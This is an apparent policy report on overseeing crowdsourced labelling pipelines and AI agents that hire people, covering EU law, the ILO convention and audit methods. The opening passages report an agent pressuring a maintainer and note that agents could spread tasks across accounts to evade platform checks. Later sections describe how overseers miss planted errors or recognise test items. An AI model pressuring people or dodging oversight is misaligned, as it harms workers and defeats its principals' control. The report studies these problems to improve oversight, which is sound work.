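Workers can refuse software just as they can refuse a person. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute described a case in which an agent pressured a software maintainer and he refused. On a marketplace, though, an agent can offer the task to the next applicant.

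RentAHuman can compare tasks that no single worker sees together. When one account asks 30 people for 30 facts about the same building, the platform can notice the pattern if it looks. An agent that spreads the tasks over several accounts or marketplaces would be harder to catch. RentAHuman also decides who may work. The lawyer who wrote the JURIST commentary tried to register from Iran and saw a message that the site's tasks weren't available in his country.

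If the agent sends each request to the model developer's computers, the developer can check those requests and train the model to refuse some of them, though it may see only fragments of the job. If the account holder has downloaded the model and runs it herself, the developer can't see what the agent is doing or switch the model off.

The account holder is best placed to know the purpose, since she gave the agent its goal, but she may know much less about the tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar describe an account named "Cursor Agent", apparently a programming assistant, that posted seven software and design jobs. They suggest that such an assistant could hire people without the programmer noticing. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), people responsible for governing AI in companies say that firms using agents struggle to oversee every one.

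Reading every task an agent posts may be impractical. If it posted one every 28 seconds, it would post about 129 an hour, and the account holder would need more than two hours to check them at a minute each. She can instead control the agent by limiting how much it spends before it has to ask her. Mehta and Deshkumar found a median price of $25 per worker, so at that price a $100 limit would let the agent hire about four people.

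Blame doesn't always go to the party with the most control. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that responsibility becomes diffuse when a user instructs an agent and the agent instructs a worker. Responsibility can also fall on the last person in the chain. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee (2026) interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they used. Some had to explain an AI system's decisions to the people affected. A worker who asks passers-by odd questions for an agent would be in a similar position, because nobody else would be there to answer if somebody called the police.

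### Can a worker have a contract with software?

An AI agent has no legal identity, so it can't owe anyone money, and a worker can't sue it for her pay. The JURIST commentary considers whether the other party to her contract is the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, or the platform.

The commentary cites an early version of the problem from *Rights, Persons, and Organizations* (1986), by the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen. Dan-Cohen imagined a company that gradually replaces its workers with machines, lets computers take over its decisions, and then buys back its own shares, so that it has no owners either. He argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this, and that outsiders would hardly notice because the company would go on selling its products and signing contracts.

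His company has no people in it, but the law treats it as a person, so a worker could sue it. An agent on RentAHuman has no legal standing, but there is usually a person or firm behind it, which suggests that the account holder is the requester. Someone who buys a drink from a vending machine makes a contract with the machine's owner, even if the owner is asleep. Similarly, an account holder who connects an agent to a marketplace and gives it money to spend has hired whoever the agent hires.

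For unpaid wages, this reply seems right. It requires only that the account holder let the agent make such offers, not that she foresaw the particular task. The worker still has to find her, which is harder when the display name changes three times. The platform can find her more easily because it knows the account and handles the payment. The JURIST commentary found that payments ran through ordinary cards and bank transfers, which can usually be traced to a named person or company. The payments in stablecoins, a kind of cryptocurrency, that The Decoder reported at the launch could be harder to trace.

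The reply is weaker when a task causes harm. Criminal guilt generally depends on what someone intended, knew or recklessly ignored, but according to the JURIST commentary, an agent with a broad goal may write an unlawful instruction that its user never saw and couldn't have predicted. Civil claims can be difficult too. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical founder who lets a team of agents run a company without oversight, and says it would be challenging to hold the founder vicariously liable, meaning responsible for what another has done.

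*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that tracing each agent to a human, which it calls "thin" identity, isn't enough. Agents may pursue goals in ways their users can't predict, so the paper argues that the law should also be able to hold the agents themselves accountable. This would require a way to tell agents apart and to recognise the same agent over time. The account named "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor" shows how hard that could be, since outsiders can't tell whether one agent used all three names.

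Holding agents accountable might help with harm that no user could have prevented. It would do little for an unpaid worker unless the agent had money of its own. It could also wrongly excuse account holders who set no limits and never required the agent to ask first.

Dan-Cohen's imaginary company would be a harder case. If it had an account on RentAHuman, the worker could sue it as the requester for her €9, but a court asking why she had walked in circles might find that no person had decided she should.

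## What the law requires, and which level of control it reaches

A worker who loses her account because of a score needs a law that holds someone responsible. The European Union has several laws that might apply, and in June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted a treaty on platform work. Many duties in these laws concern single decisions, such as a suspension. Others concern the rules behind those decisions, and very few concern the purpose of the work.

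### Human oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants. Article 14 deals with the provider, the company that develops the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, it must enable them to:

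- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system safely.

Most of the law's requirements concern single answers. The stop button affects the whole system, but an overseer who can only switch the system off can't change how it works.

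Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if there is reason to think the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

Neither article sets a minimum time for each case or a share of errors that overseers must catch. The provider has to make overseers aware of automation bias, but the deployer decides how many cases they must get through. A moderator with 14 seconds for each post can be aware of automation bias and still have no time to check. A regulator might count time as part of the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires, but the same article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

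The Act is stricter about software that identifies people from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities. If each person wrongly accepts 40% of false matches, both will accept only 16% if their errors are independent, but still 40% if the same lookalikes fool them both.

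Article 10 covers labelling directly. It requires a provider to have suitable practices for preparing training data, including "annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 10 Data and Data Governance*). This is a duty at the level of rules. If a bank has crowd workers label old loan applications to train a high-risk program, it must pay attention to the instructions it gives them, and probably to how it combines their answers. It must also look for biases in the data, and might find that its gold questions had removed every worker who disagreed with it. But the article is meant to protect the people the finished program will be used to judge, and it gives annotators no say in the categories and no right to payment.

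None of these three articles covers the social media company's classifier, because Annex III of the Act doesn't list content moderation as a high-risk use.

### Software that manages workers

The software that manages the company's workers is more likely to count as high-risk. Annex III includes systems that make decisions about people's terms of work or dismissal, assign tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate them. Recital 57, part of the Act's preamble, makes clear that this covers people who provide services through platforms as well as employees.

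The European Commission's *Employment*, a list of examples, includes one close to crowdsourcing. An online tutoring platform calculates a score for each self-employed tutor from students' ratings, completed lessons and punctuality. If the score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks, the software suspends the tutor's account for a month, and it closes the account permanently if the low ratings continue. The Commission treats this as ending a working relationship, since the tutor can no longer take on lessons. CrowdFlower's default 80% cut-off for gold questions worked much the same way.

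Software can still be high-risk when a person signs off the result. One of the Commission's examples is a ride-hailing company's pay software. People formally oversee it, but in practice the algorithm alone sets drivers' pay, and appeals rarely change it. According to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, the Commission's draft guidelines also treat hiring software as high-risk if it meaningfully shapes who gets a role, for example by ranking the candidates, even when a person makes the final choice.

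The Act covers only AI, however, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules people have written. A fixed cut-off of 80% may be such a rule. A program that estimates each worker's ability from her past answers, as LazySusan did, is more likely to count as AI. A platform might therefore avoid these duties by using a fixed cut-off, even though it is cruder.

The duties for Annex III systems don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation came into force six days earlier, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports. The new date is December 2, 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the Act was changed because technical standards were late and national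 authorities weren't ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The same regulation weakened a duty that covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to help staff learn about it. This affects the moderator who checks the social media company's classifier, because few of the Act's other duties would help her do her job.

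### When a score is already the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Under Article 22, a company may not let software alone make a decision that has legal effects for someone or affects her in a similarly significant way, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, she explicitly consents, or another law allows it. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, she can still ask for a human to intervene, give her side and contest the decision.

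In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software suggests. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about them. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had worked out their score, the agency described its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

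The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also saw that a narrower reading would leave a gap, because the lender usually couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to.

The ruling could cover many systems in which a person formally makes the final decision, because overseers often go along with a machine. Suppose the crowdsourcing platform calculates a reliability score for each worker, and an employee of the social media company decides whom to block. In one month she blocks 196 of the 200 workers below the platform's cut-off. She may have read all their answers and agreed with the score 196 times. But if she would have kept a worker with the same answers and a better score, her decision depended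 on the score. In that case, by the court's reasoning, the platform may have made the decision when it calculated the score.

A worker can use Article 22 to contest her own block, but not to change the cut-off for everyone. The GDPR also entitles her to meaningful information about the logic behind the block. Article 22 applies only if the effect on her is significant. Losing access to a platform she depends on for her income probably qualifies, but losing five cents for one rejected answer probably doesn't.

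The regulation that delayed the AI Act did not amend the GDPR, but in November 2025 the Commission separately proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR. Under that proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead.

California's law of September 2026 on dismissals that AI decides alone also leaves someone to settle how much a manager must do before a dismissal is no longer the software's decision. People at Andon Labs approved the dismissal at Andon Market, so a law limited to decisions by AI alone would probably not have changed the outcome.

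### What platforms owe their workers

The AI Act leaves the EU and its member states free to protect workers better than the Act does, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, does this for people who work in the EU through digital platforms, online or in person. Its rules on software protect the self-employed as well as employees. They cover any automated system that monitors workers or helps to make important decisions about them, even if it uses simple arithmetic instead of AI.

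A platform must tell workers which decisions its software makes or supports, what the main factors are and how much each one counts. It must also give its grounds for closing accounts or refusing payment. Workers must get this information by their first working day and again before any change that affects their working conditions. A new annotator would therefore learn that hidden test questions decide whether she can stay, though probably not which questions they are. She could also take her ratings to another platform.

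At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers, and it must involve their representatives. If it finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of someone's rights, it must prevent such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the software or no longer using it. This duty operates at the level of rules, because the platform has to look for patterns that nobody would see in a single case.

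The people who oversee these systems must have the authority to override them, and the platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing their job. It probably couldn't, for example, record a mark against an overseer for every mistaken reversal while hardly ever checking her approvals. But this protection covers only people who oversee decisions about workers. The social media company's moderator oversees decisions about posts, so the directive doesn't protect her in the same way.

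A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. If an automated system made or supported a decision to refuse payment, the platform must give the worker written reasons. She can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. Mechanical Turk did not offer its workers this kind of review.

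It is less clear whether these rights help when a requester rejects the work. The duties fall on the platform, and they apply only if an automated system made or supported the decision. A requester who read the answers herself and refused to pay might not trigger them.

Other provisions help workers act together. The platform must give them a way to contact one another privately, and it may not monitor what they write. Dynamo's organisers had to build their own website for this. Governments must also presume that a worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls her, unless the platform proves otherwise. This would have helped someone like Christopher Otey in his case against CrowdFlower.

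Data protection authorities can impose fines for breaches of the rules on software, up to the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. But the directive doesn't require a platform to tell workers who wants the results of their work, or why.

A directive takes effect through national laws, and governments had until December 2, 2026, to pass them. By late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for the directive. Eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft. The Commission can take governments to court for missing the deadline, and in 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for delays in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers. Until a worker's government passes the required law, she generally can't rely on the directive against a private platform.

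### A treaty that covers online work

The ILO's treaty could eventually protect workers far outside Europe. Delegates representing governments, workers and employers adopted it on June 12, 2026, by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2026). According to Bot Populi, the governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against it, and 14 others, including the United Kingdom's, abstained.

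The ILO's *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (No. 193, 2026) covers platform work "regardless of whether that work is performed online or in a specific geographic location". Human Rights Watch lists data labelling and content moderation among the jobs it covers.

Before a worker starts, the platform must tell her if software will check her work, rate it or make decisions about it. It must also tell her how far these systems affect her working conditions and access to work. If software makes a significant decision that harms her access to work, she can ask for a written explanation. If she loses money she is owed, her account or her job because of the decision, she can also ask for a review, where appropriate. Governments must ensure that platforms have "appropriate human involvement" in all this.

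That is much weaker than requiring a human to make the decision. Software could close an account without anyone looking at the case until the worker complained. The convention doesn't define "appropriate", and the delegates ran out of time to finish a recommendation that would have given governments more detailed guidance. The convention also lacks the directive's regular evaluations, its protection for overseers and its two-week deadline.

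A government may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if including them would cause substantial problems. It has to consult employers and workers first, and explain its reasons to the ILO. A country could try to exclude online annotators this way, for example because it found foreign platforms too hard to inspect.

Only countries that ratify the convention have to follow it, and it comes into force a year after the second ratification. Since delegates adopted it in June 2026, it can't bind any country before June 2027. In late November, Human Rights Watch was still urging EU governments to ratify it.

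### Objections from employers and platforms

During the ILO negotiations, employers' representatives argued for more flexible and less prescriptive rules, according to Human Rights Watch. Platforms do differ enough that one rule may not suit them all. A courier may work for one platform all week, while an annotator may do ten minutes' work for each of 20 requesters. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *From invisibility to protection* accepts that the convention's flexibility may make it easier for countries to ratify, but warns that workers could lose protection simply because of how a country classifies their work.

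A platform could also object that disclosing how it scores workers could help some of them write bots that get good scores. That is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but the directive requires only the main factors and their relative importance, which a platform can explain without giving away the answers. The convention also requires governments to protect commercially sensitive information.

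Having people decide costs money too. Suppose a platform suspends 2,000 accounts a month and a proper review takes ten minutes. The reviews would take about 333 hours a month, or roughly two full-time employees, which a large platform can afford. At 20 seconds per case, they would take only about 11 hours, and a person would still make every decision.

The reviewers may also do no better than the software, because people often failed to improve on a machine's decisions in experiments. This is a serious objection if the reviewer sees only the score. It is weaker if she can hear from the worker, who may have an explanation the software couldn't consider, such as a power cut halfway through a test.

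Employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the Platform Work Directive. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are delaying their laws in the hope that the EU will weaken the directive.

### Workers in Kenya and a company in Dublin

Suppose the social media company has its headquarters in Dublin, the crowdsourcing platform is American, and the workers live in Kenya. One of them, Achieng, keeps voting to leave up posts that quote a slur. She fails too many gold questions, so the platform's software closes her account, and the company refuses to pay for her last batch of work.

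| Law | What it could give Achieng | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | Reasons, a human decision and a review | She would have to do the work in the EU |
| Convention No. 193 | An explanation and a review | Kenya ratifies it and it comes into force |
| AI Act | An overseer who can reverse the decision | The date is December 2027 or later, the software counts as high-risk AI, and the company runs it |
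| GDPR, Article 22 | A person to reconsider the decision | The company in Dublin makes the decision or calculates the score |

Whether the directive applies depends on where people work, not on where the platform or the requester is. A worker in Dublin might have voted on the same post as Achieng, with both votes counting equally. If the Dublin worker gave the same answers as Achieng and lost her account in the same way, she would have all the rights in the first row once Ireland had passed its law.

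Under the convention, each country is responsible for the platforms that operate and the people who work on its territory. If Ireland ratified it and Kenya didn't, the convention would do little for Achieng. If Kenya ratified it, the Kenyan authorities might still have to enforce it against a company with no office in the country. The law of the place where the work happens should "preferably" govern her terms, but national laws and international agreements can provide otherwise.

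The AI Act and the GDPR both cover companies established in the EU, even when the people affected live elsewhere, so who runs the software matters more than where those people live. If the Dublin company scored the workers itself, Achieng could probably ask it for human review under Article 22. If the American platform scores workers outside the EU, the GDPR probably doesn't cover that scoring, so the SCHUFA ruling would help her much less. The company can therefore reduce its duties by leaving the scoring to the platform. Kenya's data protection law contains a right similar to Article 22, but she would have to enforce it against a foreign firm.

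The company could also hire annotators through an ordinary outsourcing firm in Nairobi. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* points out that workers in conventional organisations can face similar automated control but have different safeguards, because the convention formally applies only to platforms.

Even if all four laws covered Achieng, they would help her mainly with her account, her pay and information about the software. She couldn't use them to argue that quoting a slur isn't abuse. The company's gold questions can greatly increase removals of posts that quote slurs by screening out annotators who share her view. None of the four laws requires the company to measure that effect when its classifier isn't high-risk, or to ask the annotators about it. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer. It requires the very largest social networks to assess risks from their content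 moderation and lets users complain about removals, but annotators have no right under it to take part in either process.

The AI Act does ban a few purposes outright. According to AKOS, from December 2, 2026, it bans systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent. But neither that ban nor the other duties described here require anyone to tell an annotator whether her labels will train a banned system. Without asking Achieng, the Dublin company could also remove her name from her labels and use them for something else, such as a program that tracks political opinions.

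## What oversight of the whole system would require

If the Dublin company uses its labels to track people's political opinions, a moderator who corrects the program's mistakes will only make the tracking more accurate. Green makes this point about harmful systems in general and adds that a good overseer makes it harder to argue that such a system shouldn't exist. Oversight of the whole system therefore has to cover its rules and purpose as well as its outputs.

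Applied to the company's pipeline, proposals by lawyers, auditors and researchers add up to seven requirements:

- A named person answers for the purpose.
- A map shows every step, human and automated.
- The company keeps dated versions of its instructions, gold questions, cut-offs and voting rules.
- It also keeps the answers that lost the vote and those of workers it screened out.
- Workers know who the requester is and what the work is for, and they can refuse or report a job without losing pay.
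- An overseer can change the rules and stop the pipeline.
- Outsiders can inspect all of this.

### Justifying a system before using it

Green's proposal would require government agencies to justify using a program in a decision, in a written report, before adopting it. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the program was. Whether other uses were allowed would depend on how much judgement each case needs and how well the program has done in testing.

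By this test, a reliable classifier could deal with most obvious spam alone, but people would judge quoted threats if the classifier handled them badly. In cases between these two, people would decide alone unless experiments showed that the classifier helped them. The agency would run these experiments first with laypeople and then with the staff who do the job, and keep monitoring the results after adopting the classifier.

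The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed a similar rule for surveillance technology in 2018. City departments must publish a report on how they want to use the technology, and the council discusses it in an open meeting before approving or rejecting it.

Requiring an executive to sign a statement of the system's purpose would move responsibility from the overseer to the heads of the institution. At a social media company, the statement could say that the labels will be used to train a classifier to remove abusive posts. If another team wanted the labels for tracking political opinions, it would need a new signed statement first. The executive must have the authority to refuse, because otherwise the requirement would only add another person to blame.

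Approval by elected officials suits a private company less well, because a government with the power to approve a social network's rules for removing content could use it to suppress criticism. Publishing the statement and letting independent inspectors check it carries less of this risk. Some companies already review such plans themselves. According to Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies, DeepMind introduced a central ethics review of each team's plans for data work. That review checks whether the plans follow guidelines on the treatment of workers, not whether the product should exist.

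### Designing the overseer's job

Crootof and colleagues recommend regulating the people and the machine as one system, because accidents that look like human error often have other causes. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators uncovered the reactor's core, but one instrument showed an open valve as closed, and none measured whether water covered the core. Since then, American regulators have required some applicants for reactor permits to design control rooms around what people can and can't do.

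American rail rules are more detailed. Screens may use no more than seven colours, and train operators must get enough warning before they have to act. Companies must also write down their assumptions about human performance so they can later compare them with experience. Under such a rule, the social media company would have to state that it expects a moderator to judge a post in 14 seconds, and then find out whether she can. Crootof and colleagues concede that such heavy regulation is expensive and may be harder to justify where failures don't endanger lives.

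They also suggest that a medical program might respond differently to a doctor who notices a mistake with one patient, the head of a practice who sees a pattern, and a hospital deciding when staff should use the program. The company could likewise let a moderator restore a post and a senior overseer change the voting rule or stop the pipeline. The overseer would need a plan for stopping it, since threats would stay up if the classifier were switched off. She could go back to the last version that worked and send doubtful posts to people.

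The senior overseer's other duties must not discourage her from using these powers. Crootof and colleagues describe doctors who have to consult a program's score before prescribing opioids. Officially the doctors may overrule the score, but they risk prosecution if they do. An overseer whose bonus depends on how many posts the pipeline processes would face a similar but milder conflict.

### A map and a history

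*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes an internal audit with five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. During mapping, auditors record how the company develops the product and who contributed to it. They also interview the engineers, because decisions that make sense separately can combine badly. For example, one team may set a strict gold-question cut-off to keep out bots, a second may show workers only posts the classifier is unsure about, and a third may give moderators a high quota. Together, these choices could mean that nobody notices the company is removing harmless song lyrics.

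Language-model agents can make a pipeline harder to follow. In *Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization*, Sabbaghziarani, Baker and colleagues (2026) audited a pipeline they had built, in which agents standardised the labels of brain-imaging data. Letting an agent see a proposal from an earlier step barely changed its agreement with the reference labels (from 0.857 to 0.870) but doubled agreement on what to do next (from 0.409 to 0.830). Someone who checked only the labels would have concluded that the earlier step hardly mattered. A later error in the order of the rows erased most of the diagnostic signal without affecting any of these scores.

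The company also needs a history of its rules. Each label would carry the date and the version of the instructions, gold questions, cut-off and voting rule that produced it. If a user asked in June why her post had come down in March, staff could look up the March rules. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a test of how AI agents respond to false accusations, usefully requires anyone who revises a scoring rule to have the affected sample labelled again before reporting results. It also keeps the experts' original labels so that others can examine where the experts disagreed.

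Datasheets, which document how someone collected a dataset, cover part of what oversight would require. But according to *Locating Risk* (2025), datasheets and similar documents focus on models and data collection, and far less effort has gone into telling workers about the risks of a task. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) reports that requesters also tend to describe only the data they consider good and to mention workers only to blame them for bad data. If a company deletes the answers of everyone who fails its gold questions, which are test questions whose answers it has already decided, it also deletes any evidence that the test removed careful workers who disagreed with those answers.

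### Counting the results that flip

With the stored answers, an inspector can measure how much the voting rule matters. Suppose the company's 10,000 posts received these votes:

| "Remove" votes out of three | Posts | Majority rule | Unanimous rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,500 | Remove | Remove |
| 2 | 900 | Remove | Keep |
| 1 | 1,600 | Keep | Keep |
| 0 | 6,000 | Keep | Keep |

The company uses majority vote and removes 2,400 posts. If it required all three votes, it would remove 1,500, so 900 results, or 9%, would change. The workers disagreed on 2,500 posts, so no rule that follows unanimous votes could change more than 25% of the results.

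The inspector can try several other rules. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists majority vote, averaging and statistical models such as Dawid and Skene's as ways to combine labels. She should count the posts whose result changes as well as compare totals. If a rule that weights workers by accuracy restored 300 posts and removed 300 others, the total would still be 2,400, but 600 posts would have a different result.

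She should also check which posts flipped. Suppose 500 of the posts quote a slur, and 190 of the 900 flips are among them. The rule then determines the outcome for 38% of those posts but only about 7% of the others. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026) found similar unevenness in labels for the actions of AI agents. Two sets of annotations agreed about 98% of the time overall but only 82% of the time on one label, which accounted for half of all the disagreements.

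A rerun can't show which rule is right, or how people would have voted under different instructions. If the company's software stops asking after two matching votes, there is no third vote to count, so the company would have to buy extra votes for a random sample of posts. The rerun should also include votes from workers who failed the gold questions, or it will miss the effect of removing them.

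The University of Washington researchers made a related comparison when they tested LazySusan against majority voting, but no operator appears to have published a rerun of its own working pipeline.

### Planting errors for the overseer

An overseer's confidence is poor evidence that she catches mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. They often missed the defects while feeling highly confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new way of displaying an agent's work. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change.

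A better test is to plant errors. The company could take 14 harmless posts, mark them for removal as if the classifier had flagged them, and mix them into a moderator's ordinary work. If she restores all 14, an inspector can conclude with 95% confidence that she catches at least 80% of such errors.

To see why, suppose that she catches exactly 80%, and that each post is independent of the others. Her chance of catching all 14 is

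0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044, or 4.4%.

The chance would be smaller at any lower catch rate. Because it is below 5%, the inspector rejects the idea that her rate is 80% or less. Thirteen posts wouldn't be enough, since 0.8¹³ is about 5.5%. She would need to catch 29 out of 29 to rule out a catch rate below 90%, and 59 out of 59 to rule out one below 95%.

A good moderator can easily fail this test. Someone who catches 90% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching all 14, so one miss doesn't show that her rate is below 80%. A test with 22 errors could allow one miss and still rule out a rate below 80%.

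The test also needs correct removals, because a moderator who restored everything would catch all 14 errors. If 10% of the removals she reviews are wrong and she catches 80% of those errors, she improves the results only if she overturns fewer than about 8.9% of the correct removals. If the test included 33 correct removals and she upheld them all, that would rule out a rate that high.

The calculation fails if she recognises the planted posts, perhaps because they come from accounts with no history. Suppose she recognises half of them and always restores those. She can then restore 80% of the planted posts while catching only 60% of the errors she doesn't recognise as planted, so a perfect score rules out only rates below 60%. If she recognises nine in ten, she could catch 30% of real errors and still get a perfect score 36% of the time.

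*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgements in science, offers one way to look for this problem by comparing a neutral condition with one that explicitly calls for an audit. If the moderator catches many more errors when she knows about a test, her score is a poor guide to how well she does on an ordinary day.

Planted errors, like other gold questions, test people against preset answers, so a moderator may fail just because she disagrees with the company's policy. The inspector should therefore use clear breaches of the written rules and choose some of the cases herself.

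Overseeing the whole system also requires someone to keep the reviews. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026) describes an audit of 47 care reports containing 69 planted errors. Usable final reviews existed for only 22 of the reports, all from one group, so the audit provided little information about the others.

One planted case per person, as in Anthropic's experiment, can't show whether a particular tester is reliable. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests a check that overseers can't recognise. Companies would record which outputs people had reviewed, which defects turned up later, and how long it took to find them, though this log would miss any defect that nobody finds.

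### Telling workers what the work is for

Partnership on AI's *Responsible Sourcing of Data Enrichment Services* (2021) advises clients to explain, as far as possible, what a task is for and how it fits into a larger project. It says consent forms and confidentiality agreements should include context on how the client will use the results. It also cites research in which learning a task's purpose made workers more motivated, and a recommendation against penalising workers who refuse a task.

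Later documents from Partnership on AI leave out the purpose of the work. Its *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* (2022) cover pay, pilots, choosing workers, instructions and communication. Its *Transparency Template* (2024), a draft list of questions for companies, has no question about whether workers know who the client is or what it will do with their work. Fairwork, a research project that scores platforms on working conditions, has a stricter standard that requires clients to make a good-faith effort to tell workers the purpose of the job.

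For marketplaces where agents hire people, Mehta and Deshkumar propose that agents be accurately labelled, that risky kinds of task carry warnings, and that a person approve any listing above a set level of risk. They would also stop requesters from cancelling payment once people have applied. Of 37 listings marked completed on RentAHuman, 35 showed no hired worker. Mehta and Deshkumar see this as a sign that requesters often take work without paying, though some may simply have closed listings they no longer needed. For a job like the walk in Porto, the listing would also need to give the account holder's name and reason for the request.

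A paid right to refuse needn't cost much. The 2022 guidelines already say that clients should pay for time spent reading instructions. If the social media company's instructions take three minutes to read and it pays $15 an hour, a worker who reads them and refuses would get 75 cents. If 100 out of 1,000 workers refused, the company would pay $75. It could limit each worker to one paid refusal per job, so that nobody could refuse repeatedly for the money. It should also record how many people refuse, because the remaining votes may no longer represent the whole group.

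Workers also need someone to whom they can report concerns. According to Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration*, DeepMind's research teams must always pay workers a living wage and give them a way to contact the team. But a worker who objects to the purpose of the work would be complaining to the people who chose it. The company should send such objections to the overseer who can stop the pipeline, or to an outside inspector.

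### Secrecy, cost and biased answers

Gold questions need to stay secret, but an inspector can see them without publishing them. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* notes that internal financial auditors typically have unrestricted access to a firm's records and staff. Hiding the client's name from workers is harder to defend, because a client that fears leaks can ask workers to sign a confidentiality agreement and still tell them who they are working for.

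Cost is a stronger objection. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that most organisations can't afford comprehensive tests of agents that act in many steps. Human review can also be expensive, and its cost can be hard to predict from a system's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. For 10,000 posts at a minute each, the difference would be 16 hours of review.

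Keeping records takes little work, and rerunning stored votes needs no new labels. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* also allows a lighter audit where less is at stake. Its example is a photo booth that takes a picture when someone smiles, although even this could fail autistic people whose expressions differ.

Knowing the purpose may also change people's answers. A worker who dislikes removals might click "keep" more often if she knows her labels will train a classifier. The company can measure this by telling a random half of the workers the purpose at the start and the others after they finish, before it uses their answers. If the first group votes to remove 24% of posts and the second 27%, disclosure may have lowered the removal rate by about three percentage points. Workers who learn the purpose late should be able to withdraw their answers and keep their pay.

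### Audits on paper, and who checks the inspectors

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with tests of whether overseers catch errors. A checklist might ask whether there is a stop button and whether overseers have been trained, but a company could meet both requirements even if nobody had ever dared to press the button. Testing gives better evidence, but it takes expertise and money, and the results may not apply elsewhere. They suggest starting with a checklist and adding a test where the answers are unclear. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

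*AStockArena* (2026), which audits AI agents that make investment decisions, has a good rule for missing evidence. It records a gap when the records can't confirm that an agent passed a check, just as it does when they confirm a defect. An operator could still invent records, so inspectors should also run their own tests, such as publishing harmless posts from ordinary accounts to see which ones the company removes.

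That leaves the question of who checks the inspectors. Software can help, but it needs checking too. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026), two researchers rechecked 234 cases from a system whose automated judge looked for wrong database queries. Most were cases the judge had flagged, and 148 were false alarms.

The parties can check one another, so there is no need for an endless chain of inspectors. Workers can report the company, inspectors can test its overseers, and outside researchers can repeat the inspectors' count if the company publishes anonymous votes. None of them has to be perfect, but they shouldn't all depend on the same employer. If the company chooses and pays the inspector, for example, she has a reason to be lenient.

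### Which requirements survive

The map, the dated rules and the stored answers are still justified despite all these objections, because they take little work, inspectors can keep them confidential, and the other checks depend on them. Having a named person is also still justified, provided she can refuse a use. A senior overseer and regular planted errors make the most sense where mistakes do serious harm, because both take skilled people's time. Workers should know who requested the work and what it is for, though sometimes only after they have given their answers. Outside inspection is worth having only if a law or contract gives inspectors access to the records.

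Organisations have tried parts of this, mostly outside crowdsourcing:

| Requirement | Closest example in use |
|---|---|
| Someone answers for the purpose | Cambridge's council must approve surveillance technology |
| A map of the whole system | American rail rules require hazard logs and written assumptions about people |
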